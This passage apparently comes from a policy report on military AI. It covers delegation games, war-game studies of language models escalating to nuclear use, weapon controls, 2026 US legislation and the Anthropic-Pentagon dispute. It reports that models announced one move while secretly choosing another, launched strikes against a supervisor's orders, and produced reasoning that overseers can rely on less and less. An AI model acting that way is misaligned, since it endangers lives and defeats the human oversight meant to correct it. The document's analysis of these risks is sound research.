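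|---|---|---|
| A is restrained | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A delegates | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here an army that is sure of its rival's restraint does best by being restrained too. It delegates only out of fear. Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will be restrained:

value of restraint = 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

value of delegation = 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is better when *p* is above one half, so two governments that both want restraint can still end up at 2, 2 if each thinks the other will probably delegate.

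Repetition is one of two changes that can help even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each army stays restrained until the other delegates, and then delegates in every later round. An army that breaks this arrangement gains one point at first but loses one in each later round, so restraint is at least as good as a breach if the chance of another round is at least one half. This works only if the armies can detect a breach, and it fails in a crisis that either side expects to be the last.

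The other change is to include the harm from accidents. In the prisoner's dilemma, delegation always gains an army one extra point. If it also risks shooting down the army's own aircraft, and the expected loss is more than one point, restraint becomes better whatever the rival does. American commanders made a similar choice in Iraq in 2003, when they gave up speed by putting Patriot launchers on standby after the loss of the British Tornado.

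### Air defence, cyber operations and crises

Air defence resembles the prisoner's dilemma in one respect, since a ship under missile attack gains from automatic fire whatever the enemy does. But both sides need not end up worse off, as they do in the dilemma when each follows its own interest. An enemy whose guns also shoot down missiles automatically is no more likely to attack, and both navies may be safer than if neither had such guns. Systems that can also fire at crewed aircraft are more dangerous, because one mistake can start another round of fighting.

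The prisoner's dilemma fits fast cyber operations much better. A defender who waits for approval may lose the network, and an attacker who waits may find the weakness fixed. Neither side can see whether a person approved the other's last action, so threatening to punish delegation in later rounds would do little to deter it. But an intrusion that spies spend months preparing can easily wait another hour for approval.

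The assurance game is the better model for a crisis between nuclear powers. Leaders want to keep the decision for themselves, and they gain little by starting a war sooner as long as enough of their forces would survive to retaliate. The danger is that *p* falls, because a government that hears its rival boast about automated command may conclude that the rival has already delegated the decision.

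New technology can also change the payoffs a government expects. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that aggressors often start wars because they believe they can win quickly, and that this belief often rests partly on new technology. Its examples include Germany's railways in 1914 and American precision weapons in 2003. AI could encourage the same belief by seeming to offer a way to eliminate an enemy's leaders in the first hours. In the assurance game, a lone delegator gets 3. If a general persuades his government that the figure is 5, the government believes it is playing a prisoner's dilemma. He may be wrong, as the German planners were, but the government would discover the error only after the war had begun.

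The Hudson Institute warns that rules on autonomous weapons may "only tie the hands of good people", because countries that ignore the rules will be faster. This objection is good when countries face a prisoner's dilemma and nobody can detect violations. It is much weaker when delegating decisions to AI causes accidents, or when each government would hold back if it expected the other to.

### What former defence leaders concluded

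In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said the United States would not give machines authority over lethal decisions, except where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber and electronic warfare. But he added that the country might face a competitor more willing to delegate such decisions to machines, and would then have to decide how to compete. In 2021 he published seven principles for using autonomous functions in combat while preserving human judgment and responsibility.

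General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, drew a different lesson. He told a Senate committee in 2017 that it was not reasonable to put robots in charge of whether to take a human life. He thought adversaries might build such weapons anyway, and wanted the United States to study them and exploit their weaknesses. Neither game includes this option. An army that learns which decoys fool its enemy's software puts the enemy at a disadvantage for delegating, without delegating anything itself. This works only if the army finds the weakness before the weapons do serious damage.

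Ash Carter signed the original Directive 3000.09 as deputy defence secretary in 2012 and later became secretary. In a 2022 essay on the ethics of AI-assisted decisions, he was concerned with who is responsible for a machine's actions, though he did not expect a person to approve every action of a fast machine. He imagined telling reporters, after a strike had killed civilians, that the machine had done it, and thought that nobody would or should accept this. His principle makes clear who must answer for a mistake, whether the weapon is fast or slow, but it doesn't explain how a commander could prevent one.

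General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs from 2019 to 2023, puts more weight on catching up. Milley and Schmidt (2024) argue in *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future* that the United States must adapt faster than its adversaries. They write that China's military has built an AI commander with supreme authority in virtual war games. Beijing does not let AI make command decisions in live operations, they say, but it may eventually do so, and other states may too. They still want American military AI to remain under human command and be tested constantly, even if China refuses to cooperate. The article discloses that Schmidt has long invested in defence companies.

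Those two aims can conflict, but one of their proposals partly reconciles them. They would give small units more freedom to make combat decisions and train leaders to use it. Junior officers on the spot can decide sooner than a distant headquarters and keep fighting when the enemy cuts communications. An army can therefore act a good deal faster by delegating to people, although not fast enough to intercept a missile.

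### Language models in simulated crises

Milley and Schmidt also cite war games in which AI models escalated suddenly, sometimes to nuclear war. Two of the best-known experiments are *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) and *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). They tested models from 2023 and 2024, so they are now out of date. The main tests of newer models are *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), although those models have successors too.

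| | Models | Runs | Choices | Nuclear use | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and an untuned GPT-4 | 10 games per model in each of 3 scenarios; 14 turns per game | 27 actions | 0–0.2% of actions; about 7% for the untuned model | None |
| Lamparth and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | 80 games per set-up; 2 moves per game | 21 actions | Not an option | 214 experts in 48 teams |
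| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games; 329 turns in all | 30 options | In 95% of games | None |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 American and Chinese models, including GPT-5.2 | About 380,000 answers to questions in four areas | 5 options in a crisis | Under 2% of crisis answers for every model | None |

In Rivera's game one model controlled eight imaginary countries, and after each turn another model summarised what had happened. The researchers scored every action, from −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start, and none of their scores fell significantly over the fortnight. In a scenario that began without any conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Some scores jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern they could use to predict these jumps. The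 untuned model once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." It had not had the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

The size of the scores depends partly on the scale. For example, two peaceful moves cancel out one show of strength, which is worth 4 points, so an agent that makes all three scores zero. The researchers had also given some countries conflicting goals, so even the scenario without an initial conflict was not entirely peaceful. Milley and Schmidt write that the models escalated more than people did, but this evidence doesn't support that comparison because no people played the game.

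Lamparth's team compared language models with human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. Groups of experts advised the American president during the crisis, and again after a new AI weapon had misfired and killed Chinese crew members. The models played the same scenario by simulating a team's discussion. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. That number fell to ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the more advanced models' choices were less like the experts'.

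However, the models were sometimes less aggressive than the experts. All three were more likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to recommend letting the AI weapon choose targets automatically. A clearer difference was that the simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed. Describing the players on some teams as strict pacifists and on others as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the teams' actions. The human experts also changed course less abruptly. Of the human teams that began with calming actions, about 65% later took aggressive ones, compared with 73% to 86% for the models.

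In Payne's more elaborate game, two models lead rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both models announce an intention and secretly choose an action, which can differ from the announcement. There is a small chance that an accident makes the chosen action more violent, and the opponent cannot tell that it was an accident. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of an accident and once because Gemini chose it. The models could make eight forms of concession, from a minor one to complete surrender, but never chose any. After one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other backed down only about a quarter of the time.

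GPT-5.2 was cautious in games with no fixed end and lost all of them to the other two models. When the scenario set a time limit, it escalated sharply as the limit approached and won 75% of its games. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have thought it safe. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change.

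But the rules pushed the players to escalate. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough territory won outright, so conceding usually meant losing territory. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently under the same rules. This is true, and it shows that the rules do not explain everything, but it does not show how often any of the models would recommend nuclear use to a government that would have to live with the results.

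The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues gives a very different impression. Each model makes one recommendation per crisis, with no opponent and no points to win. All eight models almost always avoided nuclear use, though they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It used nuclear weapons in 64% of its games for Payne, but in fewer than 2% of its crisis answers in the benchmark. Part of the gap is arithmetic, because a game gives a model many chances. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance per turn would lead to nuclear use in roughly

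1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%

of games. The rest probably comes from the rules, the deadlines and the opponent. A model's rate of nuclear use is therefore not a fixed property of the model that a buyer could look up, as one might look up the range of a missile.

### How much the wording matters

Small changes to a model's instructions or settings can greatly reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of Rivera's game with one small model, ten times for each change. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut its average escalation score by 57% and stopped its nuclear attacks. Lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is, cut the score by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

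One small model in one game is not enough evidence for that conclusion. If fewer than 50 words can make a model less aggressive, different words might make it more aggressive, and a frightened official may write the instructions in a crisis. The experiment also did not measure whether the less aggressive countries achieved their aims. A model that always recommended backing down would score very well even though it would be useless to a country under attack.

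The language of the question can affect a model's answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models read the same nine-round history and then made one decision about a nuclear launch, with only the language changing. According to Jensen and colleagues, some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. In the benchmark, models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not claim to know whether this is bias or reflects real differences in the two countries' strategies.

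The models also often changed their answers when a question was repeated. In the benchmark, each model answered every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and not on others. An official who asked only once would not know that a second attempt might give the opposite advice. Consistency does not guarantee caution either, since Gemini was the most consistent model in crises and also chose nuclear use most often.

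Nobody has established why the models escalate. Rivera's team suggested that they had learned from scholarship that deals more with how wars grow than with how they end. Training does not seem to have removed the problem by itself. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 later models that found similar behaviour, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders. Stronger reasoning did not help. League and Dawson ran their own game between two nuclear-armed AI players. Their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), also treats the cause as unknown and calls for research to find it. Without an explanation, a government cannot tell whether a fix that works in one game will work in the next.

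### From a game to a government

A government can ask for more information, consult allies, send a private message or wait until morning, rather than choose from a list of 30 actions. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of crisis questions, models chose it 19% of the time, often to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. The study's main results therefore leave out some of the compromises diplomats would look for first.

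The person or program that umpires a war game can also skew its results. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns of "escalation-through-adjudication", one of five ways war games with language models can mislead. If the model acting as umpire describes an unclear naval manoeuvre as an attack, every player responds to an attack. Matlin argues that such games should not inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit, and that for now they should be used to test the models themselves. On that view, Payne's results give good reason to distrust the models as advisers but do not reliably predict what states would do.

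Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models can stand in for people. She argues that even a model that copied human decisions in a game would not capture how weird people are. Human war games have a related weakness, because the experts playing them know that nobody will die. But those experts bring their careers, quarrels and habits with them, whereas the simulated teams in Lamparth's study agreed about nearly everything.

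The most important gap is that the models made the choices in all these experiments. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which announces the benchmark the company built with CSIS, says AI should not make nuclear decisions. In practice, models are much more likely to write the summary or list the options that a leader reads. To learn whether that is dangerous, researchers would have to give human leaders good and bad advice from a model and see how often the leaders changed their decisions. Jensen and colleagues list this among the studies still to do.

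### Whether AI could slow a crisis down

AI could also give leaders more time. Suppose a government has 12 hours to respond to a rival's troop movements, and its staff need eight of them to translate, check and compare reports. If software does that work in two, the leaders have ten hours to think instead of four. But they could also use the saved time to take more action. In the campaign against Iran, American forces used faster planning to strike more targets.

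Better information could prevent some wars. In 1962, software that spotted the Soviet tactical warheads in photographs of Cuba could have given McNamara and his colleagues a strong reason not to invade. Lamparth and colleagues, despite their warnings, say cheap simulations could help states test more ways to deter an enemy and avoid accidental escalation, and that models could improve human forecasts.

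In one of Payne's games, Claude, playing as a national leader, recognised that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for the start of an attack, and de-escalated. In another game it recognised the same danger and escalated anyway. That would be a terrible failing in a commander, but it matters less in an adviser, because a leader can read the warning and make a different choice.

In the assurance game, evidence that a rival is holding back raises *p* and makes restraint safer. Knowing exactly where the rival keeps its missiles, however, raises the reward for striking first. AI is already good at finding vehicles in photographs but much less reliable at judging what a foreign leader intends, so it may improve the more dangerous kind of information sooner. AI can also produce false information. Early in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky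 telling his soldiers to surrender. Checking a more convincing fake during a crisis, with only minutes to do so, could take all the time that better software had saved.

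## Controls in weapons, staff procedures and national rules

When software saves a targeting staff six hours, the commander can use that time for checking or for attacking more targets. A commander under pressure will often choose more targets, so an army that wants the checking done has to build it into its weapons or require it through its procedures or the law.

No single control would have prevented all the failures in Iraq, Gaza and Iran. Requiring a second officer's signature would not have saved the school in Minab if both officers had read the same outdated file. In Iraq, an officer ordered the Patriot launchers readied without realizing that this would also let them fire, and a newer photograph would not have corrected his mistake.

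| Control | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on target type, area and duration | The weapon meets people or objects its user did not foresee | Real targets outside the limits escape |
| Abort, and a safe default when contact is lost | The situation changes after approval | An enemy can stop the weapon by jamming it |
| Independent evidence for the reviewer | The file is wrong or out of date | Drones, analysts and time to collect it |
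| Minimum review time for high-risk strikes | Approval is too quick to find errors | Moving targets get away |
| Two-person approval | One officer is careless or acts without authority | More staff, and each officer may rely on the other |
| Realistic tests, repeated after updates | The software fails in conditions nobody tried | Improvements reach the troops later |
| Decision logs | Nobody can find the cause afterwards | Secrets to protect, and more cautious officers |
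| Incident reporting | The same fault recurs in another unit | Staff time and embarrassment |
| Authority to suspend a system | A known fault stays in service | The army may lose the system when it needs it |

### Limits inside the weapon

The risk from a weapon that searches for its own targets grows with the area and the time it has. Suppose a lorry that the software would mistake for a missile launcher enters a certain valley once every 50 hours on average. A drone that searches the valley for two hours has about a 4% chance of meeting one. If drones search a district 20 times as large for a week, and such lorries are equally common there, the expected number is

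20 × 168 ÷ 50 ≈ 67

In the second case, the user has given the same software many more chances to be wrong. Restricting the weapon to objects that are military by nature, such as a transmitting air-defence radar, would remove most of the lorries from the calculation. However, a launcher in the next valley would survive, and the commander would need better intelligence before sending the weapon.

An abort button works only while the weapon can receive its signal. If a drone is designed to continue its attack unless ordered to stop, a jammer near the target also blocks that order. A drone that attacks only while it keeps receiving permission is much safer, but a cheap jammer can stop its attack. With that requirement, Ukraine's army would lose most of what it gained from drones that steer themselves through the last few hundred metres.

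A reasonable compromise is to let such a drone finish its attack on the vehicle the pilot marked, but only within a set time and distance, and to make it ditch if it loses track of that vehicle. Designers still have to decide where it comes down, because it will be carrying explosives and could land in a village.

### Evidence, time and a second signature

Independent evidence is the most valuable control on staff because it can reveal errors that no amount of reading would. Targeting software could require such evidence by withholding a target's coordinates until a reviewer has opened an image taken within, say, the past week. In the Minab case, the platform reportedly displayed a warning that the intelligence was old, and staff went ahead. A block would be harder to ignore, but it would also delay lawful strikes whenever cloud hid the target. A senior officer would therefore need the power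 to override it and would have to record their name and reason.

Requiring a minimum review time for planned attacks adds less work than one might expect. If an army requires ten minutes for each of 100 high-risk strikes a day, the total is under 17 hours, or about two officers' shifts. But if the target is a launcher that will drive off in five minutes, the same rule means losing it. Commanders would therefore need an exception for urgent targets, and almost any target can be called urgent. Counting the exceptions would show whether the rule still had any effect. An officer can also let the ten minutes pass without looking at the file, which is another reason to measure how many planted errors reviewers catch.

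Two-person approval protects best against one person acting alone, which is why nuclear forces use it. It is less effective against errors that both people share. In the earlier example of software output with 100 errors, an analyst who had only the software's file caught 27. A second, equally careful analyst reading the same file would raise the total only to about 30, whereas independent sources raised it to 81. An army that can afford only one should therefore choose an independent source over a second analyst.

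### Tests, records and the power to suspend

An update that corrects one error in a machine-learning system can introduce another, so tests of the old version are only partial evidence about the new one. Engineers can replay thousands of recorded scenes overnight at little cost, but field trials against a team trying to fool the system take weeks and use up equipment. In Ukraine, where each side keeps changing its jamming, an army that put every update through full trials would send out drones that no longer worked. It makes more sense to match the testing to the change, since a new radio frequency needs much less testing than a new target recogniser.

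A useful log would record which version of the software ran, what evidence the reviewer opened and for how long, which warnings appeared, who overrode them, and which targets reviewers refused. A drone that explodes on impact destroys its own memory, so it would have to send its record before the attack. Logs cannot prevent an error the first time it happens. An enemy who steals them can also learn the army's methods, and officers who expect a lawyer to read every entry may hesitate when they should act.

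Many language models write out their reasoning as they work, and overseers read this record for signs of error or deceit. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that the record is becoming less reliable for this purpose.

If a model recommends striking a building as a headquarters, staff could therefore learn more from rerunning the model without the report it cites as its main evidence than from reading its explanation. If the model still recommends the strike, the recommendation was based on something else. This test takes extra computing and a few minutes, which is acceptable for a planned strike.

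Incident reports should include near misses, since an officer who cancels a strike on the wrong building has discovered a fault at no cost in lives. She may not report it if the report could damage her career, or her unit's. Somebody must also be able to act on the reports. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its weapon makes one wrong attack in 10,000 uses, and the army agrees beforehand to suspend the weapon if it makes two in the first 2,000. If the claim is true, the expected number is 0.2, and the chance of two or more is

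1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2) ≈ 1.8%

The rule would rarely ground a weapon that was as good as promised. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the rule would ground the weapon about 59% of the time, which is useful but far from certain. The commander whose offensive depends on the weapon should not hold the power to ground it. Somebody should also test the suspension itself, because under the American standby order in Iraq in 2003, one switch could still both prepare and release the missiles.

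### How Directive 3000.09 reviews a weapon

The Department of Defense already requires several of these controls for autonomous weapons. *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), describes who must approve a weapon under Directive 3000.09, and the directive lists what those officials must check.

1. The service that wants the weapon works out whether it needs a senior review.
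2. Before formal development, three officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They look for a design that allows appropriate human judgment, keeps to the intended time and area, and makes unintended attacks unlikely. They also need a plan for realistic tests and a first legal review.
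3. The service builds the weapon and tests it, including against what an enemy might do to it.
4. Before anyone uses it in operations, the under secretary for policy and the vice-chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. They need the test results, trained operators, controls that those operators can understand, and a final legal review.
5. After later changes the weapon goes through testing again, with checks that the update has not weakened its safety features.

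Some weapons skip the senior review, though not the testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming objects in sudden or massed attacks;
- similar weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations;
- systems that use non-lethal, non-physical means, such as jamming, against objects.

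The second exemption makes sense for a ship's anti-missile gun, but it probably also covers Patriot, whose operators helped to kill three allied airmen. A service can also avoid the review by classifying a weapon as semi-autonomous. This is easier because, as Tan points out, doctrine alone may separate semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. The three officials may never review target-list software used at a headquarters.

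In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review of a weapon, but not the legal review. Congress has gradually increased its oversight of this process. Since the defence act for fiscal year 2024, the department has had to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The act for 2025 required annual reports on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029. The act for 2026 added a requirement for an unclassified notice within 30 days of each waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and how long the waiver should last.

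Basumallik and colleagues found a gap in that last rule, which does not require a second notice when a waiver runs past its expected end. A weapon could therefore stay in service for years under a waiver granted for a brief urgent need. They suggest that Congress require updates and consider writing parts of the directive into law.

The directive is still only a policy, which the department can rewrite. No public account shows that the department has made the update President Trump ordered in June 2026. If it has, the committees should have received their briefing, which the public has no right to see.

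### The Senate committee's framework

A law would be harder to rewrite. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a framework that is the most detailed attempt at one so far. Republicans accepted it although most of it came from two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The official title of their *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* lists its first purpose as setting policy on "maximizing autonomy and artificial intelligence systems". The senators want the department to use more of these weapons under firmer rules.

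The controls Liang lists include human supervision, enough monitoring data for operators to carry it out, records of how a system chose its targets, a way to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control.

The committee's text would also put the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing. The department's independent testing office would have to confirm that systems work in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries". A central repository would hold records of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so that each service could learn of faults found by the others.

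These items address real failures. A record of target-selection data would have helped investigators in Gaza, and a repository might have spread what testers knew about Patriot before 2003. The framework is less clear about weapons that lose contact with their operators. If supervision must be possible at every moment, the rule forbids drones that search alone behind enemy jammers. If a system only has to be capable of being supervised, a drone with a radio complies even when it receives no signal. The committee's general support for autonomous weapons suggests the second reading, under which the framework would govern a weapon's design much more than the last minutes of an attack.

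The bill is firmer on nuclear weapons. It would categorically ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate one, turning a pledge into law, but it does not cover warning or targeting. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) adds that the bill would forbid using AI systems to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The headline overstates the ban on killer robots, because the bill would prohibit lethal force by AI only "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", and the existing meaning of that phrase permits autonomous weapons.

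Several rival bills went further on particular points. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban AI from nuclear targeting. The bill text published by the U.S. Congress also lists deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorised autonomous action as model behaviours of concern, which a conventional weapons test would not cover. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) would require rules identifying accountable individuals for each system within 90 days. It covers weapons whose AI only recommends or ranks targets, so it addresses the problem of target lists more closely than the directive does. But it still refers to weapon systems, so a program running on a headquarters computer might fall outside it.

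The committee took the phrase "ultimate human responsibility" from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The Act defines this responsibility as an ability that a human has, which is better than defining it as a duty to take the blame. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that Kelly got his provision into the committee's bill.

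The House wrote much less. Its version gives the department a year to update its policy and requires procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. The House Armed Services Committee also included an AI incident-reporting programme, next to a section on deploying AI models rapidly. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had passed only in committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

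On 8 December 2026 House leaders released a new text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, with the kind of joint explanatory statement that accompanies a compromise between the chambers. Carter (2026), in *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?*, noted that the bill left out a further $350 billion the White House had wanted. When the text appeared, Congress still had to pass it and the president had to sign it, so the Senate committee's framework does not yet bind anyone. The framework may not have survived the negotiations intact, given how little the House had asked for.

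### Faster adoption and fewer testers

While Congress was drafting these rules, the administration was pressing the armed forces to move faster. In his AI strategy memo of January 2026, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a system does what its users intend. In a weapon, imperfect alignment can mean attacking the wrong people, so somebody would have to compare that risk with the risk of delay for each system, a comparison whose result the memo assumes.

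*Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) describes the June memorandum as an order to speed up adoption. The memorandum gave officials 120 days to revise procurement so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers. The matching safeguards have later deadlines under the defence act for 2026, which gives the department until June 2027 to finish a standard method for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to apply it to its major systems. Companies release new models several times a year, so some may be replaced before anyone assesses them.

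"Major" also means a system with at least 500 users in the department. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems may have far fewer. One example would be a tool that advises 40 planners on how China would respond to a blockade. The requirement would not make the department assess such a tool, though it could still choose to.

Independent testing may shrink too. The administration's budget request would cut funding for the department's operational testing office by two-thirds, according to Liang, and Hegseth had already ordered its staff cut by about half in 2025. The Senate committee would give this office the main job of checking autonomous weapons. It takes 30,000 tests without a failure to show that a weapon's error rate is probably below one in 10,000. A third as many would show only that it is probably below three in 10,000. The effect of the cuts depends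 on which tests the office drops. Supporters argue that the office duplicated work and delayed weapons, and simulation can replace some trials. But the services that want a weapon have less reason than an outsider to look for its faults.

Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command raises the same conflict of interest. He announced it on 30 September as the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service would add its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, schedules talks with Congress by the end of December, a nominee for commander by 7 January, and a first working capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare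 Command*).

A new combatant command needs authority from Congress. If Congress does not pass legislation, the memo's fallback is for the defence secretary to delegate the powers he already has. The memo describes the mission as building cheap uncrewed forces quickly and at scale, and that description does not mention testing or human judgment.

The Senate committee wants a similar body, and its *Senate Bill 4784* would create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. According to a summary by the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, the commander would also be the main operational test authority for such systems. One command could learn from every service's mistakes and train all operators to one standard. But the officer whose success depends on fielding these systems would also be testing them, so the power to suspend a system would be safer with someone else.

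### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's answer

Suppliers can also impose controls, as Anthropic tried to do in 2026. It had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. In the talks that followed, Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the department wanted access for all lawful purposes.

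Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but that current models were not reliable enough to run them, and he offered to help with research to improve their reliability. On surveillance, he argued that AI could combine scattered, lawfully obtained data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not adapted to this.

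Department officials replied that they had no interest in either use and that a private company should not dictate military decisions. They also feared depending on a supplier that might refuse a request or change its product during an operation. Anthropic answered in court that it could not switch off models already running on the military's classified systems. Both sides said they did not want Claude to run weapons without people, but they disagreed about who would interpret the limit in a doubtful case.

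After Trump's order of 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. American forces began bombing Iran the next day while still using Claude inside Maven. Anthropic's supporters could cite this continued use to question how dangerous the product was, though the department could reply that it was worried about this very dependence.

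OpenAI reached its own agreement within hours of Trump's order. The company described three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The weapons clause it published is narrower, barring the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, so that clause alone rules out very little.

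OpenAI pointed to other protections. Its models would run only in the cloud, not on the weapons, and its own security-cleared staff would stay involved. The contract also refers to the rules as they stood when the parties signed, so a later weakening of the directive would not loosen the contract. Running in the cloud makes a model hard to use in a drone that has lost its radio link, but it doesn't stop a model from ranking targets at a headquarters. OpenAI's terms rely more on the government's existing rules than Anthropic's do, which rely more on the supplier's own wording.

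Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for the company on one designation. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported the judge's findings that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation".

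On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's other designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to see building Claude further into its systems as a national-security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

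Both rulings can stand because they concern different powers. The power that the appeals court upheld is enough to support restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work, so Anthropic's victory in San Francisco does not by itself end those restrictions. The company said after the September ruling that it was considering whether to seek further review. Neither court had to decide whether AI may run an autonomous weapon or whether Anthropic's limits were wise.

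### Whether suppliers or governments should set the limits

There is a strong case in principle for elected governments, rather than suppliers, to set the limits on military AI, because voters can remove a president or a senator but not a chief executive. If each supplier sets its own terms, an officer in a joint headquarters may have to work out which questions she is allowed to ask each model. Suppliers also cannot see most classified uses, so they can rarely tell whether the military is keeping to their terms. A supplier may also drop its limits when it needs the revenue.

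Yet this argument works only if a government has set the limits. In February 2026 Congress had passed no law defining appropriate human judgment, and the department could change its directive by itself. When the law sets few limits, "all lawful purposes" permits a great deal. By June the Senate committee had taken up both of the issues Anthropic had raised, so the company's refusal probably helped to start the process of public decision on matters that the department had said were not the company's to decide.

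Anthropic's claim that its models are not reliable enough to choose human targets describes a technical limit, like a crane maker's statement of how much its crane can lift. A supplier should be free to state such limits because it knows the product best, and customers who exceed them do so at their own risk. Anyone who disputes a limit should do so with tests, which is another reason to want an independent testing office. How far a government may watch its own citizens is a political question, and engineering knowledge does not qualify a company to settle it. Legislators should decide, and courts should enforce their decisions.

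A supplier that disagrees can still decline to sell, but the government can then buy elsewhere. The June memorandum's preference for several suppliers makes this easier, so one company's refusal will seldom prevent a use that the government wants. In the long run, supplier terms are useful as warnings but cannot adequately replace law. Punishing a company for its terms, beyond ending the contract, would discourage future warnings, though the judges disagree about whether the government did this.

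### British and Chinese rules

Britain's rules cover more kinds of software than the American directive but receive less outside scrutiny. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and the government has said that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. A 2024 internal directive, JSP 936, applies to AI throughout defence, including planning and analysis tools. It requires senior officers to take responsibility for AI in their organisations and higher-level approval for the riskiest projects. Software that produces target lists would therefore be reviewed in Britain even if no one called it a weapon. But Parliament, unlike Congress, which must by law be told about waivers, has no statutory right to be told about exceptions.

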